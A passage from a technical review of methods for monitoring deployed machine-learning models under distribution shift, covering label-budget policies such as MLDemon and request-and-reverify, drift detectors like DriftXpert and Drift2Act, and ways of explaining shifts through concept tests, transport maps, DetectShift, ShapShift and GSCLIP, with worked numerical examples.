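Unlike tests on inputs, labels reveal a rise in mistakes even when the inputs look the same as before. But no labelling policy can guarantee anything if the data may change without restriction, because the model could fail just after one check and recover just before the next. Ginart and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of any event changes by at most a fixed amount Δ from one case to the next. "The model is right" is one such event, so accuracy changes by at most Δ per case. If Δ is 0.0001, accuracy can change by at most seven percentage points over 700 posts.

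They defend the assumption by pointing out that many systems handle hundreds or thousands of cases an hour, while many real changes take days or weeks. But a software update that starts storing monthly income in a yearly field would break the assumption overnight, and MLDemon would keep running without its guarantee.

### What 35 labels can show

Suppose the moderator checks 35 posts in a row and finds that the model was right about 30 of them. The estimated accuracy is 86%, with a standard error of

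√(0.86 × 0.14 / 35) ≈ 0.059

or about six percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 74% to 97%. For the difference between two such batches, the standard error is about eight points, so a fall from 86% to 80% could well be chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

Ginart and colleagues used batches of 35 in all their experiments. The three policies they compared differ only in when the next batch is requested.

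### Periodic querying and request-and-reverify

Periodic querying follows a fixed timetable and does not use the inputs. If the platform can label 5% of its posts, the moderator labels 35 in a row, skips the next 665, and then repeats the cycle. Until a new batch is complete, the program reports the accuracy from the last one.

Request-and-reverify collects labels only after a check of the inputs raises an alarm. In Ginart and colleagues' version, the program compares the latest posts with those around the last labelled batch, for example by the model's average confidence on each set. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the moderator labels 35 posts. Otherwise, the program keeps reporting the same accuracy.

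The policy comes from *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018), which aimed to detect shifts and update the model rather than estimate its accuracy. After an input alarm, the program requests labels for cases from before and after the suspected change and runs a second test. One version trains a classifier on the earlier cases and tests it on the later ones, then does the reverse, and checks whether the errors are unusually high compared with those on shuffled data. The other runs a two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input together with the label. An alarm from this version also points to a particular input, though it may only mean that the input's own distribution has changed.

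The second test removes the first test's false alarms. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover a shift the first test missed, because nobody requests labels unless the first test raises an alarm.

### How MLDemon decides to wait

MLDemon starts from the periodic timetable and skips labels only when it has evidence that they are unnecessary:

1. The moderator labels a batch, and the program calculates how much accuracy has changed since the previous batch.
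2. The program also calculates how much the inputs have changed between the two batches.
3. It fits a straight line to all such pairs so far, to predict the change in accuracy from the change in inputs.
4. At the end of the usual wait, it uses this line to judge how far accuracy may have moved since the last batch.
5. If the last estimate is probably still close enough, the program waits for one more post and checks again. If not, the moderator labels a new batch.

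The judgement in step 5 combines two probabilities that the old estimate is still within the tolerated error. The first, a, comes from the age and size of the last batch. The second, b, comes from the line. The operator also sets q, the prior probability that the line is valid at all. The combined probability is

p = q · ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)) + (1 − q) · a

Suppose a is 0.80, b is 0.90 and q is 0.85. Then p is about 0.95. With a tolerance ε of 0.10, MLDemon waits as long as p is at least 0.90, so it puts off the next batch. On the strength of the labels alone, it would have asked for one. If the line is useless and b is 0.5, p falls back to 0.80 and the moderator gets a new batch on schedule. (The paper's printed formula for b gives 0 for a perfect line where the proofs use 1, so anyone who rebuilds the program has to reverse it.)

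When the operator cares only whether accuracy stays above a limit, the program can wait longer before asking for labels if accuracy is far from that limit. With an estimate of 90%, a limit of 70% and a tolerance of five points, the remaining margin is 15 points. If accuracy can change by at most Δ = 0.0001 (0.01 points) per post, it would take at least 1,500 posts to fall that far.

MLDemon never requests its next batch of labels early in response to an input alarm. It therefore never labels more often than its initial timetable, but it also doesn't check sooner when the inputs change dramatically just after a batch.

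### Why an input alarm alone gives no guarantee

Request-and-reverify can be close to ideal. For example, if a perfect model suddenly starts getting everything wrong and the alarm sounds at that moment, a single batch of labels is enough.

For the worst case, Ginart and colleagues imagine a stream that repeats the same input. The alarm signal then settles at a constant value. If this value is above the threshold, the program keeps requesting labels forever, even if accuracy is steady. If it is below, the program never requests another label, and the correct answer for that input can gradually change without anyone noticing. Slower change in the data prevents neither problem, so the worst-case loss of request-and-reverify has a lower bound that does not depend on Δ.

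Periodic querying has no such floor, because its estimate can be wrong for only two reasons. The batch may be unrepresentative by chance, or it may be out of date. To keep the chance error near ε, a batch needs roughly 1/ε² labels. It stays useful for about ε/Δ cases, since accuracy needs at least that long to move by ε. The share of cases to label is therefore about

(1/ε²) / (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³

Halving the tolerated error ε takes eight times as many labels. The total loss is about ε + cΔ/ε³, which is smallest when ε is proportional to the fourth root of Δ.

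| Policy | Worst-case loss when Δ is small |
|---|---|
| Periodic querying | proportional to Δ^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors |
| MLDemon | proportional to Δ^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors |
| Request-and-reverify | constant |

The worst-case loss of the first two policies grows roughly with the fourth root of the rate at which the data change, so it halves if the data change 16 times more slowly. Ginart and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this fourth-root scaling.

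MLDemon keeps the guarantee because a falls towards zero as the last batch of labels ages, so p eventually drops below the required level however good the line looks. When the task is to estimate accuracy, the extra wait lasts at most about ε/Δ cases, and the guaranteed error at most doubles. This holds only if q is below 1 − ε. With a higher q, there are streams on which MLDemon stops asking for labels, which Ginart and colleagues call dangerous. Yet they recommend setting q to exactly 1 − ε, the first value outside the guarantee, so an operator would do better to set it slightly lower.

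The guarantee is also too loose to be of much use for batches of 35. The formula in the proof requires about 1,350 labels per batch for a tolerance of ten percentage points, and with 35 labels the tolerance is about 44 points. The theory explains why the policies behave differently, but only experiments can show how accurate MLDemon is in practice.

### Spam, weather and masked faces

Ginart and colleagues tested the policies on three streams. In the first, a model had to recognise spam in an email inbox from the early 2000s. In the second, a model predicted rain from Australian weather records. In the third, a face recognition model had to identify 400 people from photographs. To imitate the start of a pandemic, the researchers made the share of people wearing masks grow slowly at first and then jump.

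The true accuracy at each moment is unknown for real data, so the researchers used the average accuracy over the latest 250 cases. They calculated the average error of an operator who never asks for a label and of one who labels every case but uses only the latest 35. They then set two error targets, 15% and 30% of the way from the lower of these errors to the higher, and counted the labels each policy needed to reach them.

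| | Spam | Weather | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the stream | 7,300 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy at the start | 92% | 86% | 38% |
| Average error without any labels | 13.4 points | 13.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Average error with every case labelled | 6.7 points | 9.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Periodic querying, strict target | 7.1% labelled | 7.4% labelled | 1.3% labelled |
| Periodic querying, moderate target | 6.3% labelled | 4.1% labelled | 0.5% labelled |

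MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than periodic querying, and in some cases about a third fewer than request-and-reverify. It never did worse than either.

On the weather data, MLDemon gained nothing over periodic querying. The line predicted changes in accuracy with a standard error of 17.5 points, so MLDemon never waited longer between queries. Request-and-reverify did about as well at the strict target and poorly at the moderate one. On the spam data, MLDemon had a slight advantage at the strict target and a larger one at the moderate target.

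The savings were larger on the face data, where masks are easy to detect in the inputs and the line's standard error was only three points. Even so, request-and-reverify missed the gradual decline in accuracy early in the stream because it requested labels only near the end, when masks suddenly became common. MLDemon detected the decline through its regular batches of labels.

These results support checking regularly rather than only when an alarm goes off, but there is less evidence that the line itself is worth using. On the spam and face data, periodic querying reached the strict target with about 15 batches, which would give MLDemon only 14 points to fit its line. Those points are also noisy, because even when accuracy holds steady at 86%, two batches of 35 differ by nearly seven percentage points on average by chance. At the moderate target on the face data, periodic querying needed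 only about 200 labels in total, so even with a 40% saving, the expert would label only 80 fewer photographs.

The fixed batch size also makes all three policies look better than they should. An operator who actually labelled every case would average over far more than 35 cases and get a much smaller error than the table shows.

### Experts who answer at once and are always right

Ginart and colleagues assume that experts answer immediately and that their labels are correct. Both assumptions suit tasks that a person can judge on sight, such as spotting spam, but not the lender's task. No expert can tell from an application whether the applicant will repay, so the lender has to wait for the outcome.

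Mistaken labels distort the accuracy estimate. If a moderator gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 5% of the time, a model that is right on 86% of posts appears to be right on about 82%. This bias may not matter much to someone watching for a decline, as long as it stays constant. But if a less careful moderator takes over, the reported accuracy falls even though the model is as good as before.

On a busy platform, 35 consecutive posts may arrive within a few minutes, and Sunday night posts may differ from Monday morning posts. Ginart and colleagues mention a variant of periodic querying that requests single labels at regular intervals and averages the most recent ones, using as many as a batch would contain. This would spread the sample over the day.

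The expert contributes only labels. These are enough to show that the shift has reduced the model's accuracy, but not which inputs changed or why. A moderator who reads 35 posts may well notice that the model's five mistakes all involve a new slang word, but MLDemon has no place to record that. Someone who later investigates the fall in accuracy would have to find the word again in those five posts.

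### Labelling only the unfamiliar cases: DriftXpert

MLDemon determines when experts label data, and they then label whatever cases come next. DriftXpert, a system for detecting attacks on computer networks, instead selects which cases experts label. Zha, Kang and colleagues built it for companies that cannot store old traffic or pay people to label all the new traffic (*Navigating the Latent Manifold*, 2026).

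DriftXpert takes each flow, a record of one network connection, and computes its representation with the intrusion detection model. It sorts the historical flows into a few clusters of similar ones and measures how far they lie from the centre of their cluster. The limit for a normal distance is

mean distance + α × standard deviation of the distances

and any flow beyond it is an outlier. For each cluster, the program then divides the share of outliers among recent flows by the share among historical ones. In one test, 9,190 of 45,676 recent flows in a cluster were outliers, compared with 169 of 6,936 historical flows. The shares are 20.1% and 2.4%, and the ratio is about 8.3. A ratio above 1 suggests a shift, and the operator decides how high it must be before the model is due for an update.

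Experts need to label only the flows that the program detects as shifted. At a company with millions of users, Zha and colleagues found that 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows had shifted from one month to the next, so experts would have had to label about 3% of the sample.

The detector was less precise on public data. When the shift affected only part of the traffic, it classified 81% of flows correctly as shifted or unshifted. Averaged over those two groups, its recall was 84% and its precision was 50%. Because very few flows had shifted, these figures imply that the detector flagged about 19% of all traffic and that fewer than one in a hundred flagged flows had really shifted. It also missed about one in eight shifted flows. Experts checking the flagged flows would spend nearly all their time on ordinary traffic. When the shift affected the traffic as a whole, average precision and recall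 were both about 82%.

Unlike MLDemon's labels, these serve as training examples of the new traffic, and a person can also examine the flagged flows. Like the top-ranked images in *Failing Loudly*, the flagged flows cannot be used to estimate the model's overall accuracy. If a new attack closely resembles normal traffic, the detector does not flag it, so no expert sees it.

### Triggers, timetables and budgets

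In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (November 2026), Cao measured the trade-off that Ginart and colleagues had described in theory. Only labels can justify an alarm in this study, and the policies differ in how they decide when to request them. An input-triggered policy requests every label once the average of the inputs looks unusual. A label-history policy requests labels in bursts, continuing if errors accumulate and pausing if they don't. A hybrid policy runs both and splits the budget between them.

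If the label-history policy labels one case in 100 and a change occurs just after a label, the policy can't detect it for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that when labels are this scarce, no policy that looks only at past labels can avoid a delay of roughly this length. A change in the inputs, however, can trigger labelling at once.

The experiments applied models trained on Californian census data to other states. For one model, which predicted travel times, the policies could request labels for 0.2% of cases in normal conditions. When a harmful shift also changed the inputs, the input-triggered policy raised an alarm after roughly 860 to 1,050 cases. The fastest of three label-history policies took 18 to 19 times as long.

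The policies ranked in the opposite order when Cao increased the model's errors without changing the inputs. In all 500 runs, the input-triggered policy failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 cases. The label-history policy failed to do so in two runs and the hybrid in 49.

The input trigger also requested many labels after harmless shifts. A model that predicted income made errors on 17.1% of Californians but only 14.9% of people in Washington, DC. Because the inputs had changed, the policy still requested labels for about 99.8% of the DC cases. The hybrid requested nearly every label in Alaska, after another harmless shift. Cao had set the label budget on Californian data, and nothing limited the number of requests after a change.

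Both failures that Ginart and colleagues cite against request-and-reverify therefore occur with real records. MLDemon avoids such heavy label use because an input alarm can never add labels to its timetable. However, when the alarm is right, MLDemon is slower to respond than an input trigger.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents *Drift2Act*, a system that also uses evidence from the inputs to decide how many labels to request. It draws the cases at random from a recent window and allows for labels that arrive late. It requests more labels when the current estimate is too uncertain, so it does not depend on an input alarm alone. It then uses the labels to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system passes cases to people and prepares to retrain the model or return to an older version.

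Here the model may continue only while labels show that it is good enough, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm only when labels show that the model has become worse. Showing that a model is good enough can take many labels. After 35 labels without a mistake, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate such bounds, gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 21% at the 95% level, so a model with a limit of 20% would have to stop.

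Lamaakal and colleagues recorded no safety violations when they tested Drift2Act on microscope images from a series of hospitals, with a 20% limit and labels that arrived 50 steps late. The same controller without the bound had seven violations, and a monitor that only raised alarms had 46. Drift2Act cost 24.6 units to run, compared with 18.7 for the controller without the bound and 3.2 for the monitor. One label costs 0.05 units and retraining costs 12. Drift2Act also estimates the probability that a shift is a covariate shift, a concept shift or a change in one subgroup, which gives an operator slightly more information than an accuracy figure. But it learns to make this distinction from artificial shifts.

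Other recent work is about choosing which cases to label when the number of labels is fixed. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divides the cases into groups, samples more heavily from groups likely to contain errors and corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the 1,000 cases where its confidence is low and on 0.1% of the 9,000 others. Its overall error rate is about 1.1%. With 200 labels drawn at random, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points. With 100 from each group, it is 0.41 points, and random sampling would need more than 600 labels to match that. Estimates from Marsigli's method remain unbiased even if the guesses about where errors lie are poor, although very bad guesses can eliminate the gain in precision.

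*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) assumes, like MLDemon, that change is gradual. It estimates current performance from the original training labels alone, calculates how uncertain that estimate is, and selects the new cases whose labels would reduce the uncertainty most. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a single label budget both to check a deployed model and to decide whether to change it. One label can serve both purposes because it shows whether the current model and each possible replacement were right about that case.

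### Language models as labellers

A language model can label cases far more cheaply than a moderator, but it makes mistakes, which MLDemon does not account for. Zhang and colleagues' method, which corrects synthetic labels with a few true ones, was designed for this situation. They tested it on a small language model that answered questions from several standard collections. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. The questions became harder from step 200, and by step 280 the model's average error had passed the tolerated level.

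With the true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The next table shows the step at which the alarm came, on average, when another language model labelled the remaining questions. The "fixed" version always gives these synthetic labels full weight, while the "adaptive" version adjusts their weight according to how well they have matched the true labels so far.

| Labelling model | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
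|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best labeller shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. With a fixed weight, the weakest labeller hardly helped.

The choice of questions may have put some labellers at a disadvantage. To make the stream harder, Zhang and colleagues kept questions that another Qwen model had answered wrongly, and three of the five labellers are also Qwen models. Models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, and a labeller that repeats the deployed model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. The monitor then needs more true labels to detect the decline.

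## Naming what moved: concept tests and transport maps

MLDemon leaves the operator to find out what changed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, divide this job into locating the shift, which means finding the affected cases, and explaining it, which means describing the change in terms a person can understand. They argue that nobody can formally define a shift explanation, because which explanations are useful depends on the field and the problem.

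Concept tests and transport maps describe what changed in the data without writing sentences. Concept tests rank properties that people have named in advance, such as size or position, by how much they have changed. Transport maps give a rule for turning the old data into the new, such as adding $5,000 to every income.

### Testing concepts

*Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) kept the pipeline from *Failing Loudly* but changed the representation. Black-box shift detection tests the outputs of a classifier trained for one task. The paper's method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD), trains a network to predict several named properties of each image, called concepts, such as the outline, size, rotation and position of a simple drawn figure. A second model predicts the label from the concepts alone, so they form a "bottleneck".

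CBSD predicts the concepts for source and target images, runs a two-sample test on each concept and reports a shift if at least one has changed. It then ranks the k concepts by a concept shift score, where tᵢ is the test statistic for concept i:

CSSᵢ = tᵢ / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k)

If the statistics for size, outline and rotation are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, size scores 0.75 and the others 0.125 each. Statistics of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same scores, so the scores do not show how large the shift is.

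One version of CBSD keeps only the most likely value of each concept and uses chi-squared tests, which can distort the ranking of concepts. When nothing has shifted, a chi-squared statistic averages about one less than the number of possible values, or about 39 for a concept with 40 values and 2 for a concept with three. A small shift in the second concept could therefore rank below no shift at all in the first, so an operator should read the p-values before the ranking.

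### Squares, hearts and coloured rooms

Wijaya and colleagues tested CBSD on two collections of computer-drawn images. dSprites shows white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background, and the classifier identified the shape. 3dshapes shows a coloured object in a room, and the classifier identified the object's combination of size and shape. The researchers changed the target images in various ways, such as by removing images of objects of a particular size, and repeated each test 100 times with between 10 and 10,000 target images.

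On dSprites, CBSD detected medium-sized changes in the mix of sizes and positions. Black-box detection never detected them from the predicted outline alone, and from the full probabilities it did so only in some cases with many images. The classifier was trained to predict outlines, which did not require it to preserve information about size or position, much as the hospital models' task did not require information about the new scanner they missed. When the researchers removed images with one outline, CBSD and black-box detection both worked well, while principal component analysis and random projection failed.

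The rankings also matched the changes. Outline ranked first when the researchers removed one outline, size when they changed the sizes, and horizontal and vertical position when they moved the figures. The rankings matched even though the network predicted position correctly only 87% to 88% of the time. A test can still work despite such errors because the network makes them on both source and target images.

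CBSD would be harder to use on real photographs. A program drew these images from every combination of the concepts, so changing one concept doesn't change the others. In face photographs like those in the Oregon State study, adding beards would also add men, and CBSD would report both. The network also needs training images labelled with every concept, which the drawing program supplied automatically but people would have to add to photographs by hand.

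### A change that is not on the list

CBSD can describe a shift only in terms of the concepts on its list. When Wijaya and colleagues added random noise to dSprites images, CBSD reported that every concept had changed, size and rotation most of all, although noise does not change a shape's size or rotation. Noise was not on the list, so it showed up only through the network's mistakes. An operator who trusted the ranking would look for larger or rotated shapes that were not there.

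Other changes may leave the predicted concepts unchanged, and CBSD does not detect them. If a hospital's concepts cover signs of disease but not image quality, a new scanner could go unnoticed or be mistaken for a change in the patients. Whoever writes the list of concepts has to anticipate the kinds of shift that might occur.

### Moving the old data onto the new

Transport maps do not need such a list if the features already have a meaning, as the columns of a table do. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, define an explanation as a readable map T that moves each source case x to a new position T(x), so that the moved source data resemble the target data. The simplest map moves every case by the difference between the two means:

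T(x) = x + (target mean − source mean)

Many maps usually fit the same data. Suppose the source cases are 0 and 1 and the target cases are 2 and 3. One map sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, and another sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 2. Both reproduce the target data exactly. The optimal transport map is the one that moves the cases least, usually measured by squared distance. The squared distances add up to 4 + 4 = 8 for the first map and 9 + 1 = 10 for the second, so the first is optimal. Its average squared distance, here 4, is the squared Wasserstein distance W² between the two data sets.

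The best map may move every case differently, which nobody could read. Kulinski and Inouye therefore restrict it in one of two ways.

A k-sparse map changes at most k features. The program picks the k features whose means differ most. For those features, it then either adds the difference in means to every case or replaces each case's values with the ones optimal transport assigns.

A k-cluster map pairs source cases with target cases by optimal transport, sorts the pairs into k clusters, and moves all the source cases in a cluster by the same amount. Because different clusters can move differently, the map can reveal a change that leaves every average the same. In the earlier example where low and high earners swapped loan sizes, a map based on the overall means shows no movement, but a map with two clusters can show loans growing for low earners and shrinking for high earners. If both features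 have the same scale, however, swapping the incomes and leaving the loans alone requires exactly as much movement, so the data give no reason to prefer either explanation.

### Simple maps and faithful maps

A larger k brings the moved data closer to the target but makes the map harder to read. To help an operator choose, Kulinski and Inouye calculate how much of the distance a map removes:

PercentExplained = 1 − W²(moved source, target) / W²(source, target)

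Suppose the source and target data follow normal distributions with equal covariances, and the means of three features move by 2.0, 0.1 and 0. The squared distance is 2.0² + 0.1² + 0² = 4.01. A map that changes only the first feature accounts for 4.00 of this, or 99.8%. Adding the second feature brings the figure to 100%, but few operators would need that detail.

However, the answer depends on the units. If someone records the second feature in centimetres instead of metres, its mean moves by 10 rather than 0.1, and the squared distance becomes 104. The best one-feature map now changes the second feature and explains 96% of the shift, although only the units have changed. Kulinski and Inouye warn about this. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units but assumes that one standard deviation matters equally in every feature.

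Most real shifts involve more than one feature. Kulinski and Inouye compared 443 benign with 239 malignant breast tumours, described by nine features. Moving every tumour by the difference in means explained about 50% of the shift with four features and nearly 80% with all nine. A map that could move each tumour differently explained 100% with all nine, but any unrestricted transport map would do so, because it sends the source cases to the target cases. A map can therefore score perfectly by copying the new data without summarising it.

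### Incomes, comments and tissue slides

In another experiment, Kulinski and Inouye treated the men in a 1994 US census data set as source data and the women as target data, using age, education and income. The difference in means showed that women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn more than $50,000. A map with four clusters suggested that the gap was largest among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women.

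This is more useful than one average, but the fall from nearly 100% to 38% is not the gap between all middle-aged male and female graduates. The program used income to form the clusters, so it had grouped together men who already earned more than $50,000.

The next experiment used online comments about men and women, with about 30,000 words as features. The table shows the share of each shift that a map explained by changing ten words.

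| Source and target comments | Same change for every comment | Different change for each comment |
|---|---|---|
| About women, about men | 2.8% | 16.8% |
| About women: non-toxic, toxic | 0.3% | 10.5% |
| About men: non-toxic, toxic | 0.4% | 12.3% |

The more flexible map scores higher because it can add the word "man" to some comments and not others. But the operator sees the same entry, "+ man", for both maps, so the list doesn't show which comments the map changed.

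Kulinski and Inouye noticed that some plural words became rarer in toxic comments while some singular words became more common, and suggested that toxic comments tend to target individuals. The evidence is weak, because "people" also became more common in both toxic groups and the ten words leave almost 90% of each shift unexplained.

For images, Kulinski and Inouye trained a StarGAN network to translate pictures from one data set into the style of another. The operator compares each original with its translation to work out what changed. On tissue slides from the five hospitals in Camelyon17, the pairs showed that each hospital stains its slides a characteristic shade. A developer could respond by varying the colours of the training images.

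On celebrity portraits, the same network could turn blonde hair brown but failed at larger changes, like adding a hat or making someone bald, because networks of this kind tend to preserve the content of a picture. An operator looking at the pairs might conclude that hats had nothing to do with the shift. Yet nearly everyone in the study by Olson and colleagues found the added hats in real photographs, so translation can hide a change that is otherwise easy to see.

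Kulinski and Inouye did not test any of their explanations on users. They treat a map with a smaller k as easier to understand. That is plausible for two maps of the same kind, but it does not show that people understand either one.

### Which part of the distribution changed

These maps treat labels as just another feature, if they include them at all. A lender also needs to know whether the applicants have changed or the relation between applicants and defaults. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, present DetectShift, which tests five things separately: the inputs X, the labels Y, both together, the inputs for each label (X|Y), and the labels for each input (Y|X). It measures each change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). This is the average, over the target data, of the logarithm of how many times more common a case is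 there than in the source data. The parts add up in two ways:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

The total divergence for the label shift in the lending table at the beginning is 0.058. In the first sum, 0.004 of this comes from the inputs and 0.054 from the relation of label to input. In the second, all of it comes from the labels and none from the distribution of inputs within each label. Both sums are correct, but the second is simpler here and suggests using the correction formula for label shift.

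Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to monthly credit records from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020. The divergence in the inputs grew from the start. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the first months of the pandemic, changes in the labels and in their relation to the inputs made up a larger share of the total divergence. The researchers speculate that banks had relaxed payment terms.

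In a second experiment, the researchers mixed handwritten digits from another collection into MNIST. DetectShift found a change in the inputs but no clear change in how labels depended on inputs (Y|X). The researchers then gave more weight to training images that resembled the new data, which improved the classifier's predictions. This approach requires some labelled target data, and the test for a change in Y|X keeps its intended false-alarm rate only if Y|X is modelled accurately.

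### Comparing explanations on census data

Few studies measure whether explanations of shift are correct. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) compared transport maps with its own method on 250 shifts between US states and years. The goal was to explain changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's approval rate, rather than the whole shift in the data.

ShapShift uses a decision tree to divide people into subgroups and records how the share of each subgroup has changed. Suppose a model approves 10% of unemployed applicants, 40% of employed applicants with low incomes and 80% of employed applicants with high incomes. If the share of applicants with a job falls from 80% to 60%, and the share of employed applicants who have low incomes falls from 50% to 25%, the approval rate drops from 50% to 46%.

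If only employment had changed, the rate would have dropped by 10 points. If incomes had already changed, the same fall in employment would have lowered it by 12. ShapShift averages these two effects and attributes −11 points to employment. This average over the possible orders of the changes is called a Shapley value. The same calculation gives +7 points for incomes, which partly offsets the effect of employment and leaves a drop of four points.

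Bewley and colleagues adapted both kinds of transport map for the same purpose and gave all three methods seven factors. To measure faithfulness, they made each change separately and calculated the correlation between its effect on the average prediction and the effect the explanation assigned to it.

| Method | Median faithfulness | Numbers in one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse map | 0.755 | 7 |
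| Cluster map | 0.875 | up to 301 |
| ShapShift | 0.998 | typically 20 to 35 |

The sparse version is short because it names the features and their effects without showing how the features changed. The cluster version gives every feature's average in every cluster before and after the shift. ShapShift has the better balance for this task, but the researchers tested faithfulness differently for each method. They moved cases to test the maps and reweighted cases to test ShapShift, which matches how each method describes a shift. They also designed the adaptations of the maps, and no users took part.

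Hinder and colleagues instead favour explaining a domain classifier with standard tools, though the explanations can only be as good as the classifier. In an experiment, they moved a square cloud of points diagonally, added features of pure noise, and tested how well three methods found the affected points. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best, but their performance fell sharply when the change lay in combinations of features rather than single ones. The other two methods did little better than chance. In their survey, the researchers call for user studies of future explanation methods.

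### Why a description does not establish a cause

Kulinski and Inouye warn that people may read their maps as causal. The census map is easy to misread this way because it lowers the incomes of one group of men to match those of a group of women. The two groups are different people, and no man in the data took a pay cut. The map describes a difference between the groups but doesn't show whether employers, working hours or choice of occupation caused it.

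Better-fitting maps do not solve this, because many maps can fit equally well. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic Projection Alignment* that nobody can identify the map that generated the new data without further assumptions. They assume that a few features account for the shift and that the other features keep the same relation to these features and the label. For each set of features it tries, their program reweights the source cases until those features have the same distribution as in the target data, then checks how well everything else matches. It chooses the smallest set that matches nearly as well as the best one.

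Suppose the lender attracts more people with low incomes, who also ask for smaller loans. If people with a given income still ask for the same amounts as before, reweighting the old applicants by income makes both columns match the new data, and the program can report income alone. This is a better starting point for finding the cause than a list of every column that changed.

But suppose a software update has put monthly income in the yearly field. Only the income column is wrong, but its relation to loan size has changed too, because people recorded as earning $4,000 now ask for the loans of people who earn $48,000. The assumption then fails for income alone, and the smallest set that satisfies it includes loan size, which the update did not change. A transport map would do better, since it can move the incomes and leave the loans where they are. With the new low-income customers, though,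 a map would also show incomes falling, as if the existing customers had become poorer.

Feature importance rankings can mislead in a different way. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, altered age and race in US criminal justice records used to predict reoffending. The model's false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Yet SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to explain predictions, did not rank age among the five most important features before or after the change. SHAP ranks features by their influence on the model's predictions, so a feature can change a great deal without moving up the ranking.

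## Describing a shift in words: GSCLIP and its successors

With concept scores and transport maps, a person still has to put the change into words. GSCLIP, which Zhu and colleagues presented with their criticism of yes-or-no monitoring, describes the change in sentences. Given two collections of cat photographs, it might return "a photo of a cat with grass". One part of the program proposes sentences and another checks each against the images. Other systems share this design and differ mainly in where the proposals come from and how far a user can trust the check.

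### How GSCLIP finds a sentence

GSCLIP compares two sets of images that show the same main object, such as cats, and looks for a difference in that object's attributes or surroundings. Most of its candidate sentences come from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The program gives GPT-2 the start of a sentence, such as "a photo of a cat that is", and collects the most probable endings. It also fills templates with the image collection's labels, so the label "grass" produces "a photo of a cat with grass".

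The program checks a sentence against a photograph using CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and their captions, so a picture and a caption that fits it get similar lists.

For each candidate sentence, the check works as follows:

1. The program writes the negation of the sentence, here "a photo of a cat without grass".
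2. CLIP computes the representations T of the sentence and T′ of its negation. The difference T − T′ is a direction that should run from "no grass" to "grass".
3. For each image with representation E, the program computes the projection P = |E · (T − T′)|, which measures how far the image lies along that direction.
4. A t-test compares the average projection in the two sets of images.
5. If the p-value is below 0.05, the sentence counts as an explanation. The program sorts the explanations by p-value, smallest first.

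Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with T = (0.8, 0.6) and T′ = (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (0.2, −0.2). A cat on a lawn with E = (0.90, 0.44) has a projection of 0.092, and a cat on a sofa with E = (0.75, 0.66) has a projection of 0.018. If one set is mostly lawns and the other mostly sofas, the average projections differ and the sentence about grass gets a small p-value.

The vertical bars in step 3 remove the sign, which can hide a difference. A third cat with E = (0.44, 0.90) lies as far towards "without grass" as the first cat lies towards "with grass", so both have a projection of 0.092. If one set contained only images like the first and the other only images like the third, the t-test would show no difference.

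### Results against random choice

Zhu and colleagues tested GSCLIP on pairs of sets from MetaShift, a collection of 12,868 labelled sets of photographs that two of them had built. They drew 100 pairs that differ in the objects around the main object and 100 that differ in the main object's attributes. With the template sentences alone, GSCLIP had an average of 66 candidate descriptions for surrounding objects and 14 for attributes.

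A sentence counted as correct if it contained the label of either set. If one set shows cats on grass and the other shows cats on sofas, both "with grass" and "with a sofa" are correct. This makes the task easier, and a random choice from a short list would often be correct. The table compares the published results with random choice, assuming two correct sentences on each list. The random-choice figures are calculated from the average list lengths and do not appear in the paper.

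| Sentences considered | Surrounding objects, GSCLIP | Random choice from 66 | Attributes, GSCLIP | Random choice from 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 3% | 34% | 14% |
| First three | 50% | 9% | 57% | 40% |
| First five | 63% | 15% | 71% | 60% |

GSCLIP clearly does better than chance on surrounding objects. Its 71% on attributes is much less impressive than it looks, because random choice would score about 60%. The true chance level may be even higher, since short lists raise it more than long lists lower it. If half the lists had seven sentences and half had 21, the average would still be 14, but random choice would succeed within five tries 69% of the time. The result for the first sentence alone is better evidence that the check works on attributes.

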